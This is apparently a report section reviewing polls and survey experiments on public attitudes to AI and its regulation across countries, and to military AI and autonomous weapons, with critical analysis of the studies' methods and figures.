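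Distrust of AI companies helps explain the demand for rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm.

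But people have little faith in the politicians who would write the rules. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better. The standards in Quinnipiac's question may therefore have appealed to people partly because they were independent. The result might have been much less lopsided if the question had been about standards set by Congress or by Trump's appointees.

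### Slower, but still faster than China

In a CBS News/YouGov poll on 16–18 September, most Americans said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. This seems to contradict the other findings, including a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week in which 73% put safety ahead of leading the world. If "most" means at least 51% and the two samples represented the same population, at least 24% of Americans held both views.

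Wanting to slow AI development is compatible with wanting to be faster than China, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and still lead. People in the CBS poll seem to have held this view, since they wanted to slow development and very few wanted to stop it completely. Amodei takes much the same position. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop don't contradict this, because that option applied only to powerful systems and only until someone could evaluate their safety.

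The combination is no longer possible if the slowdown lasts longer than the lead. None of these questions specified how long the slowdown would last or what China would do in the meantime. They also didn't cover how people would feel about delayed medical treatments, though CBS found that hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs were one reason people didn't want to stop AI altogether.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, was impatient with the idea that the United States must do something just because China is doing it. Other people might stop supporting a slowdown if they learned that China had refused to join. In Gallup's 2025 poll, support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people imagined other countries building them first. Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report cites a 2018 Brookings Institution survey with a similar result for AI in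 warfare. A survey experiment could test whether the same is true of AI in general by adding "even if China doesn't" to one group's question about slowing down.

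## Differences between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* compares 25 countries surveyed in the first half of 2025. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited, so people in the least worried countries have mixed feelings too.

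In March and April 2025, Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries, including China and Thailand, which Pew didn't survey. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports the results. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of them said the products made them nervous. Thais, Malaysians and Singaporeans were also more excited than nervous, while North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all countries. In the US, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% overall.

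American opinion of AI has soured since 2021, but opinion in some other countries has become more favorable. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. But in India, the share who said AI products make them nervous rose by 14 points in the last year of that period.

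Age differences in attitudes also vary between countries. Older adults were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. In Israel, 46% of people under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. By June 2026, however, young Americans were more concerned than those in their fifties. Other countries may have changed in the same way since Pew's survey.

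People can view AI favourably and still worry about how it will develop. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or rivalry between major powers.

### Growth, trust and who gets interviewed

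Economic growth is one explanation for the optimism in Asia, but it doesn't fit every country. People whose incomes have risen quickly alongside new technology have reason to expect that to continue. This explanation fits China, India and Indonesia, and Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in India, Mexico and Nigeria expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. But so did more than 60% of people in Japan, where growth has been slow for three decades. Brazilians are about as worried as Italians, and Americans are more worried than the Germans or the French, whose economies have grown more slowly in recent years. South Korea's boom has also ended, though many Koreans remember it.

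Trust in government fits the pattern better. In the Ipsos data, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Pew found that 89% of people in India, where few are worried about AI, trusted their country to regulate it effectively, compared with 22% in Greece, where about half are worried. Pew also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their own country more to regulate it. However, the enthusiasm could be causing the trust, since someone who sees little danger in AI doesn't need much confidence in the regulator.

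Differences between American parties also show that greater trust in AI regulation doesn't always come with less worry about AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Three months later, the two parties were equally concerned about AI. If trust in the regulator were the main influence on concern, Republicans should have been noticeably less worried.

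The third explanation is that the samples were unrepresentative. Ipsos uses online panels, and in countries where many people are offline, those panels contain too many affluent city dwellers. Pew found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI, and that people with less education are generally more concerned. An online sample should therefore make a country look more excited about AI than it is.

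Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Pew found little concern in India by interviewing a nationally representative sample face to face. It found even less in South Korea, by telephone. But only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, so some may be unworried because they haven't thought about it. This is less likely in South Korea, since people in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI.

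Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. They found that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI followed a similar pattern. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment doesn't account for any differences between, for example, a young graduate in Lagos who joins an online panel and one in a small town who doesn't. Neither Pew's survey nor any other probability sample in this report can be used to check the online results for China.

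Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could also create false differences between countries, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements. It doesn't explain the results for China and Indonesia, though. People who agree with everything would say that AI makes them nervous as well as excited, but fewer than half of Chinese and Indonesian respondents said it makes them nervous.

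### Autonomous weapons in 26 countries

People in a country can be enthusiastic about AI in general but oppose autonomous weapons. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey, but 74% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war in a 2018 Ipsos survey. The table shows figures for nine of the 26 countries in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

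| Country | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Not sure (%) | Support among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50 | 37 | 13 | 57 |
| Israel | 41 | 41 | 18 | 50 |
| China | 32 | 60 | 8 | 35 |
| United States | 24 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| Great Britain | 21 | 54 | 25 | 28 |
| Japan | 14 | 48 | 38 | 23 |
| South Korea | 15 | 74 | 11 | 17 |
| Germany | 14 | 72 | 14 | 16 |
| Turkey | 12 | 78 | 10 | 13 |

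Ranking countries by opposition alone would be misleading, because the share of unsure respondents varied. Only 8% of Chinese respondents were unsure, so China had both more supporters and more opponents than the United States. Among people with an opinion, support was almost the same in the two countries. More than a third of Japanese respondents were unsure, so Japan had the third-lowest opposition in the table, after India and Israel, but only as much support as Germany.

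Facing an enemy doesn't explain the differences well. India and Israel have fought their neighbours repeatedly, and support for AI weapons was highest in those two countries. But South Korea has lived under threat from the North since the 1950s, and three quarters of its people were opposed. South Koreans might fear an accidental war more than they value a military advantage, but Ipsos didn't ask about that.

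The highest and lowest results are also less certain than they look. Ipsos surveyed about 500 people in each of Israel, South Korea and Turkey, and puts the uncertainty for samples of that size at 6.5 points after weighting. Its samples in India, Israel, China and Turkey also lean towards affluent, well-connected people and included nobody over 64. Opposition in China has risen 24 points since the 2017 poll, which is too fast for the figure to reflect a settled national attitude.

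### Six military uses in nine countries

The most detailed comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

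Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI are, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses don't directly involve killing and three do, and within each group the AI has increasing independence:

- Non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.
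- Lethal: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The table gives average ratings for three of these uses. The last column shows how strongly people in the same samples agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

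| Country | Satellite images | Suggesting attacks | Destroying enemy units alone | "Never" without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
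| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The system that kills without human intervention had the lowest rating in all nine countries. Non-lethal uses had higher average ratings than lethal ones everywhere, with smaller gaps in China and Taiwan than in Europe. But there was only one example of each combination of lethality and independence, so people may also have been reacting to other differences between the tasks, such as the popularity of rescuing soldiers, whoever plans the route.

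Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive" and say that every average was above the midpoint of the scale, which they give as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. They also say that the British average of 3.89 is below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4.

The mistake makes little difference to the five milder uses, which all averaged well over 4 in every country. It matters more for the autonomous system. The German average of 4.15 is barely above the neutral 4, given a margin of error of about 0.14 from 754 respondents whose ratings varied widely. The British average is too close to 4 to show whether Britons lean for or against. These averages are weak evidence of general acceptance, especially since an average near 4 can come from large groups of supporters and opponents cancelling out.

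The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. Across the six uses, an average of 28.5% of French respondents chose "cannot assess", compared with 6.6% in China. The 2018 poll had a similar gap, with 25% of the French and 8% of the Chinese unsure about autonomous weapons. About 12% of the whole sample gave no rating for any of the six uses. These people more often opposed lethal autonomy on principle and saw fewer benefits in AI, so the published averages probably overstate approval. Some people in China may also have been reluctant to tell a pollster that something the military does is inappropriate.

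The ratings are surprisingly high given that 72% of Germans and 52% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2018. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have changed minds since then, particularly in Europe. But the questions also differed. In 2018, Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, while the 2026 survey described a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield, where there might be no civilians to hit. Isolating the effect of the wording would require a survey experiment like the one Rosendorf and colleagues ran in four countries.

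### Which attitudes go with support

Jungherr and colleagues used a regression to find out which other attitudes go with support for military AI. A regression estimates how much support differs between people who differ by one point on one attitude but are alike on everything else in the model. They averaged each person's six ratings into an index and estimated, leaving out age, education and gender:

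support = country baseline + 0.45 × *benefits* + 0.17 × *hawkishness* + 0.10 × *risks* + 0.10 × *confidence in the international order* − 0.02 × *trust in major powers* − 0.01 × *principled opposition*.

Each attitude score in the equation is an average of answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The benefits questions covered, for example, whether AI will expand the economy and help governments manage crises. Hawkishness is willingness to accept military force, for example by agreeing that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. Suppose two people have the same scores on everything except benefits, where one scores 3 and the other 6. The model predicts that the second will rate military AI 1.35 points higher (3 × 0.45). The same difference in hawkishness would raise the prediction by only about half a point.

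People's opinion of AI in general predicts their view of military AI better than anything else the survey measured. One reason may be that few people know much about military technology, so they judge it by the AI they have used or read about. But the survey shows only an association, not which opinion came first. People who admire their country's armed forces, for example, might come to like AI because the military uses it.

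Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with the index as a whole. That makes sense, because people can object to machines that kill without rejecting software that reads satellite images. When the researchers analysed only the ratings of the autonomous lethal system, this opposition had a standardised coefficient of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for perceived benefits. A standardised coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference between people (one standard deviation) instead of one point on the scale, so attitudes with different spreads can be compared.

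The researchers call principled opposition a substantial predictor here, but −0.17 is small in practical terms. People whose opposition is one standard deviation stronger rate the system about a sixth of a point lower. Even going from the weakest possible opposition to the strongest lowers the predicted rating by only about 0.8 points.

This weak connection suggests that moral statements about autonomous weapons are a poor guide to how people judge a particular system. In Germany, average agreement that machines should "never" decide about life and death alone was 6.17 out of 7, but people rated a machine that does exactly that just above neutral. The word "defence" probably raised the rating, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have been more strongly linked to ratings of an offensive weapon. People may also think the rule protects civilians, but not enemy soldiers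 attacking their country. A poll that finds overwhelming agreement with the rule therefore doesn't show that people would reject every weapon that breaks it.

### Why people who fear AI support its military use

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The questions on risk covered job losses, losing control over our lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. The coefficient was 0.10 for the index, and the standardised figure was 0.19 for the autonomous lethal system, the use closest to common fears about AI.

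The researchers suggest that some people may see AI as dangerous and conclude that their own country needs it because its enemies will have it. Gallup's 2025 poll provides some support for this, since Americans became more favourable to developing autonomous weapons when they imagined other countries doing so first. But the association was fairly similar across the nine countries, whereas it should be strongest in places with a threatening neighbour, such as Taiwan and Finland, if fear of enemies were the main reason. People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite, on the idea that a disorderly world makes such weapons seem necessary.

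They also suggest that a high risk score may simply mean that someone regards AI as important. A person who thinks AI will transform everything may expect it to cure diseases, destroy jobs and win wars. People who know more about AI may also be more aware of both its risks and its uses, but the survey can't be used to test this because it didn't measure knowledge of AI.

A simpler possible explanation is that some people prefer the favourable or agreeing answer whatever the question. Nearly all the questions put that answer at the high end of the scale, so these people's scores for risks and for military AI would rise together even if the two opinions were unrelated. The Taiwanese results give some reason to suspect this. On average, people there agreed both that the use of military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military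 force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). Ipsos removed people who rushed and gave identical answers down a whole page, but that wouldn't catch a milder preference for high numbers.

The coefficient compares people who see equal benefits in AI but differ in how much risk they see, so it also doesn't mean that worried people as a group are keen on military AI. Many people who worry about AI also see few benefits in it, and the model predicts low support from them.

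### How much a person's country matters

Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Average scores on the six-use index ranged from 4.61 in the United Kingdom to 5.39 in China. That gap of 0.78 is only about half the standard deviation among Britons (1.46), so knowing whether someone is British or Chinese does little to predict their opinion.

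Differences between countries can produce striking headlines even when they account for only a small share of the variation in scores. If scores in both countries followed a bell curve, about 67% of people in China and 39% in the United Kingdom would score above 5. A newspaper could accurately report a gap of 28 percentage points, even though millions of Britons would be more supportive than the average person in China.

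About half of the variation between countries disappeared once Jungherr and colleagues accounted for people's attitudes, age, education and gender. Chinese respondents, for example, saw more benefits in AI than Americans (averages of 5.24 and 4.55) and were also more hawkish. The Taiwanese saw large benefits (5.00) and large risks (5.12), so Asian publics don't all share China's more relaxed view of the dangers. Americans saw more benefits than the British, French, Germans or Finns, which suggests that their high concern in Pew's survey doesn't come from thinking AI is useless.

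In some countries, support for military AI varied with trust in particular foreign powers. Support was higher among people who distrusted Russia in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and among people who trusted the United States in Britain and the United States itself. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan. The researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis, and the effects are tiny. In Finland, going from complete trust in Russia to none would raise predicted support by only 0.3 points.

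The 5% figure applies only to these nine countries. They do not include India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, where Ipsos found the most support and some of the strongest opposition in 2018, or Russia and Ukraine. Adding these six might well increase the share of variation between countries, particularly for the autonomous lethal system.

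## Experiments on support for autonomous weapons

The Ipsos polls couldn't show whether people opposed autonomous weapons on principle or might accept them if the weapons improved. Researchers can test this in an experiment by telling randomly chosen people that the weapon works well and checking whether they still object.

### What to call the weapons

Carpenter built a small experiment into her 2013 poll. Some of her 1,000 respondents read about "robotic weapons" and others about "lethal robots". In the treaty question, some read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, and others read the campaign's real name, which contains "killer robots".

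Carpenter's published totals, including the 55% who opposed the weapons, combine the two wordings, so they don't show whether the wording made a difference. The test could only have detected a large effect anyway, because her margin of error of 3.6 points for the whole sample means about 7.2 points for a difference between two halves. The two names in the first question are also fairly similar, since any weapon of war is lethal. A blander name, such as the "defence system" that Jungherr and colleagues described in their nine-country study, would have made a stronger contrast.

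### Reasons to want them

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, changed the facts instead of the name. He published his experiments in the journal Research & Politics in 2016. One group answered a version of Carpenter's question with no added information, and 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter's account on Duck of Minerva. Other groups first read something that might affect their answer:

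- Protection of troops: the weapons would keep American soldiers safe from attack.
- Effectiveness: some people read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.
- Foreign rivals: other countries were already developing them.

Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a talk in which Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. That probably overstates the change, since Carpenter points out that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading favourable information. But her figure can't be compared with the 48%, which includes mild opponents and comes from people who had read nothing favourable. The 50% probably comes from a different question, so it doesn't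 show how many people the information failed to persuade.

### Can a poll measure the public conscience?

Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition makes autonomous weapons a violation of the Martens clause. The original clause, in the Hague Convention of 1899, referred to "the laws of humanity" as well as the public conscience, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause when it called for a ban in its report *Losing Humanity*, and campaigners have since cited polls as evidence of what the public conscience requires.

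Opponents of a ban have attacked this use of polls at international talks in Geneva. According to Carpenter's article on Good Authority, a political science site, they said public opinion is fickle and easy to manipulate, and may come from self-interest or hype. Carpenter presented her poll at the talks as a consultant to Article 36, a disarmament group associated with the campaign for a ban. She argued that researchers can test whether people's views have a moral basis by asking them to explain their answers.

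In Carpenter's own poll, supporters of autonomous weapons rarely mentioned foreign civilians, while opponents gave many more moral reasons. When she sorted their explanations by theme, three of the four most common were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Very few people mentioned a robot uprising.

She made three objections to Horowitz's conclusion:

1. Telling people that a weapon is effective or necessary leads them towards a particular answer. Researchers who want to know what the public thinks should ask a neutral question.
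2. Horowitz gave people reasons to favour the weapons and no reasons to oppose them. Nobody read about malfunctions, dead civilians or wars that become easier to start.
3. The experiment measured when people will set their morals aside for practical gain, which isn't the same as measuring their conscience. Some people will accept torture if a pollster tells them to assume that it would stop a bomb, but that doesn't make torture acceptable to the public conscience.

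Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know whether opinion depends on context, and found that it does. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answers may not reflect a settled view. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners would supply the context. He denied that the design was biased, since some groups read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter had already shown that most people oppose autonomous weapons, so Horowitz did not include a group that read they were worse. If opposition had survived the favourable information, that would have been strong evidence that it was firm.

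He also found problems with neutral questions. A pacifist who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and her answer doesn't show what she thinks of autonomy. Many people also find it hard to put a moral feeling into words, so written explanations may not capture why they object.

Carpenter replied in the comments under Horowitz's guest post that he had given people only military necessity to consider, whereas the law of war requires commanders to weigh it against humanity. She said he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer" his questions, though she did not object to survey experiments in general. Another reader doubted that any survey could measure the public conscience in the legal sense, and thought the opinions of writers on international law might be a better guide.

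The two studies don't contradict each other. Carpenter's remains the better guide to what Americans thought before anyone had tried to persuade them. Horowitz's experiment shows that some of this opinion changes with the facts. But Carpenter's second objection is sound, because Horowitz tested arguments on only one side and so can't show where opinion would settle after a debate between both.

Her third point is less convincing, because a conscience ought to respond to some facts. Someone who drops an objection after learning that a weapon spares civilians is still thinking morally. It is easier to say that they have put advantage first if they change their mind because other countries have the weapon. So it matters which facts change people's minds, and Horowitz tested mainly military facts.

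Telling respondents about civilian deaths doesn't guarantee opposition either. In an experiment on nuclear weapons, respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill 25,000 civilians and a conventional one 100. 39% preferred the nuclear strike, which was twice as likely to destroy its target. Carpenter compared this experiment with Horowitz's work and said the nuclear experiment had ignored civilian deaths, but a reader corrected her.

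### Fewer dead civilians

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested how the risk of attacking civilians by mistake affects support for autonomous weapons. They surveyed 999 Americans online in June 2022. In their scenario, a multinational force with a United Nations mandate is fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and learns of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose remote pilot picks the target, or one whose computer picks it without further human input. All respondents read that civilians might be hit by mistake and then said which drone they would prefer the commander to use.

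One group read nothing more. The others also read how often each kind of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in past operations, and these figures varied between groups.

| What the group read | People | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures on mistakes | 216 | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to make mistakes | 202 | about 13% |
| Piloted drone slightly more likely | 188 | about 61% |
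| Piloted drone much more likely | 204 | about 66% |

The researchers report the 7%, and the other percentages are calculated from it using their odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, to 0.151, which corresponds to a share of 0.151/1.151, or 13%. A slightly higher risk from the piloted drone then multiplied those odds by 10.24. The results are approximate because of rounding and because the researchers' statistical models may adjust for other differences between people.

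The first increase, from 7% to 13%, suggests that some people assume autonomous drones make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target, on average, at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But correcting this assumption had a small effect, since about 87% still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal.

Most people who preferred a human pilot when the risks were equal held that preference weakly. About 48% of Americans seem to have this preference but give it up for a slightly lower risk to civilians. About a third chose the pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. That third is the best experimental estimate of principled opposition in the United States, and it is not far from the 41% of all respondents in the Ipsos polls who opposed the weapons and said that machines should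 not be allowed to kill.

The true share could be lower, because some of the third may not have believed the figures or read them carefully. But increasing the gap in risk from slight to large had no statistically significant effect. We would expect this if most of the remaining people objected on principle, but also if they thought the figures were false.

The 7% comes from a choice between two drones, and respondents had little reason to pick the autonomous one without any stated advantage. Someone with no objection to autonomous weapons could still prefer a pilot, so the result doesn't mean that 93% of Americans oppose such weapons. This helps explain why 38% supported them in Horowitz's first group, where people didn't have to compare them with an alternative.

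Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested whether people object to autonomous drones because nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. A fifth group, of 189 people, read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were about as likely to choose the autonomous drone as people who read only that the risks were equal, though the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of 6 points. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

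The researchers conclude that if autonomous weapons prove better at telling civilians from fighters, "the public will support them", so a ban may not last. Their results justify only the weaker claim that most people would choose the safer machine for a particular strike. A third would not, and campaigns for other weapons bans didn't need everyone's support. The researchers also doubt that the technology will necessarily improve enough, and they advise campaigners to combine moral arguments with practical ones instead of relying on today's error rates.

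### Moral objections

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also examined whether people think it undignified to be killed by a machine. This part of the study was a follow-up survey, not an experiment. A month after the main survey, they questioned 836 of the same people again and scored their concern for human dignity on three items. These were about whether even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and a machine that carries out executions. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is unsurprising, since the second item nearly restates opposition to autonomous weapons.

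When the piloted drone was even slightly more likely to hit civilians, many people with high scores seemed willing to put their concern aside. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the two drones, but 41% thought it less ethical for a computer to do the killing. Dignity therefore seems to be a poor name for what bothers people. Some who explained their choice wrote that machines lack compassion or that killing should be left to humans, but they didn't mention the victim's dignity.

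The evidence that most objections are practical also depends on how researchers sort people's explanations. One respondent thought the autonomous drone more likely to kill innocent people because a human can make the moral choice not to fire. This answer combines a prediction about error with a claim about conscience. Carpenter counted concern for civilians among the moral themes in her poll, while Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka treated doubts about a machine's ability to recognise civilians as a concern about accidents. Similar answers could therefore count as moral objections in one study and practical objections in the other.

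Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, avoid this problem by asking two separate things about each opinion: whether the person holds it as a moral conviction, and whether it is about what the weapon is or what it does. In their theory, the combination determines how stable the opinion will be. Four invented people illustrate the categories:

| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what it does |
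|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | A machine must never decide to kill | We must use whatever kills fewest civilians |
| No moral conviction | I don't like the idea of computers in charge | I want whatever wins the war |

The first person opposes the weapon on principle. The second person's opposition is just as moral, but evidence that the weapon spares civilians should change her mind. Someone like her would have looked like a principled opponent in Carpenter's poll but dropped her opposition in the Nigerian scenario. Horowitz and Maxey found in two large American surveys that moral conviction is common, but also that opponents have different reasons and that some attitudes depend on results, above all on protecting civilians. Both sides of the 2016 dispute were therefore partly right, because opposition can be both moral and conditional.

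Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied at random in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but the kind of weapon mattered even when everything else was equal. People often preferred a strike with conventional weapons to a more effective or less deadly one with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The experiment didn't include autonomous weapons. Including them would show whether people view them more like ordinary bombs or more like poison gas.

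### Rivals and enemies

Several experiments have tested whether support for autonomous weapons depends on who else has them or whom they would be used against. *AI on the Battlefield*, a preprint based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that support rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons. This is similar to the result of Gallup's question about other nations developing the weapons first.

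The researchers attribute this to concern for security. That explanation makes sense for rivals but less so for allies, since few Americans fear an attack by Britain or France. Some people may take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons are acceptable, or may not want their country to be left out.

Many experiments on autonomous weapons use terrorists as the target, as the Nigerian scenario did, so they face Millar and Moon's objection that respondents may judge the enemy instead of the weapon. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

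Changing the enemy had no significant effect, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, where three of the four researchers work. Information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries. These results make it less likely that the earlier American result depended on Boko Haram or on something peculiar to Americans.

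Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, which fits the high Chinese ratings in the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues. The similar effect of risk across countries is more informative than the difference in overall support, because any reluctance in China to criticise military technology would raise support in every experimental group there and largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

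### Japanese opinion when the machine saves lives

Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked respondents in Japan to imagine leading a country fighting in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would kill 10 of their own troops, 100 enemy troops and 100 enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would kill none of their own troops and 100 people on the enemy side in total. In June 2022, 48.8% said they would use the weapons, 24.0% said they would not, and 27.2% found it difficult to decide.

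In Arai and Matsumoto's scenario, choosing autonomous weapons cut the number of deaths from 210 to 100, yet half of the respondents didn't choose them. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that public opinion, previously negative, now tends to be positive. They had also discarded 755 of the 1,200 responses after checking their quality, so the remaining 445 people may not represent Japan.

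Everyone answered all three scenarios. Arai and Matsumoto randomised only the order of the scenarios and questions, although they call the study a randomised controlled experiment. In the second scenario, remote weapons replaced autonomous ones, and 57.1% would use them. In the third, the country at war was Japan, which was defending itself, and 58.4% would use autonomous weapons. These shares were 8.3 and 9.6 points higher than in the first scenario. Arai and Matsumoto describe both increases as statistically insignificant, but the margin of error on the differences would be about 6.5 points even if the answers had come from separate groups of 445. Comparing answers from the same people is usually more precise, so the preference for human control and the effect of self-defence are probably both real.

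Human dignity was the Japanese respondents' most common reason for refusing to use the weapons. Of the 107 who refused, 51 chose dignity, 31 chose the lack of responsibility for mistakes, and 13 chose technical failure. The Americans hardly mentioned dignity, but this difference may be due more to the form of the question than to culture. The Japanese respondents picked a reason from a list that included dignity, while the Americans had to think of their own.

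Men were much more willing than women to use the weapons. At a given age, the odds that a woman would use them were a little less than half the odds for a man. But in the United States in 2013, Carpenter found that men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, and women were more likely to be unsure.

### A nuclear threat from a computer

Fear of a machine's mistakes can also benefit whoever controls the machine. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A fully automated version would leave out the officer. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such a system would make a threat more frightening.

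Schwartz and Horowitz's preregistered experiments used a scenario set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the final decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. Participants were asked whether Britain should attack anyway, so the study measured willingness to give in to a threat, not support for automating nuclear weapons.

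They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Among those who read about the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. A treatment effect is the difference between the averages of two groups, and for a yes-or-no outcome the average is simply the share who say yes:

effect = 20.0 − 10.9 = 9.1 percentage points.

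A third group read a vaguer threat, so each group probably had about 267 people. The margin of error on the effect is then

1.96 × √((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.109 × 0.891)/267) = 0.061,

or 6.1 points. Automation therefore probably raised strong opposition by between 3 and 15 points. But Schwartz and Horowitz singled out this answer as the most notable. Overall support for defying Putin only varied between 42% and 47%, and a 5-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. Across the whole seven-point scale the effect was significant.

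Automation also raised respondents' estimates of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat, by about 12 points, and of the chance of an accidental launch, by about 13. In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, leaving out a blunt sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still raised both estimates, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer significant. That sentence may have caused part of the original effect on willingness to defy him.

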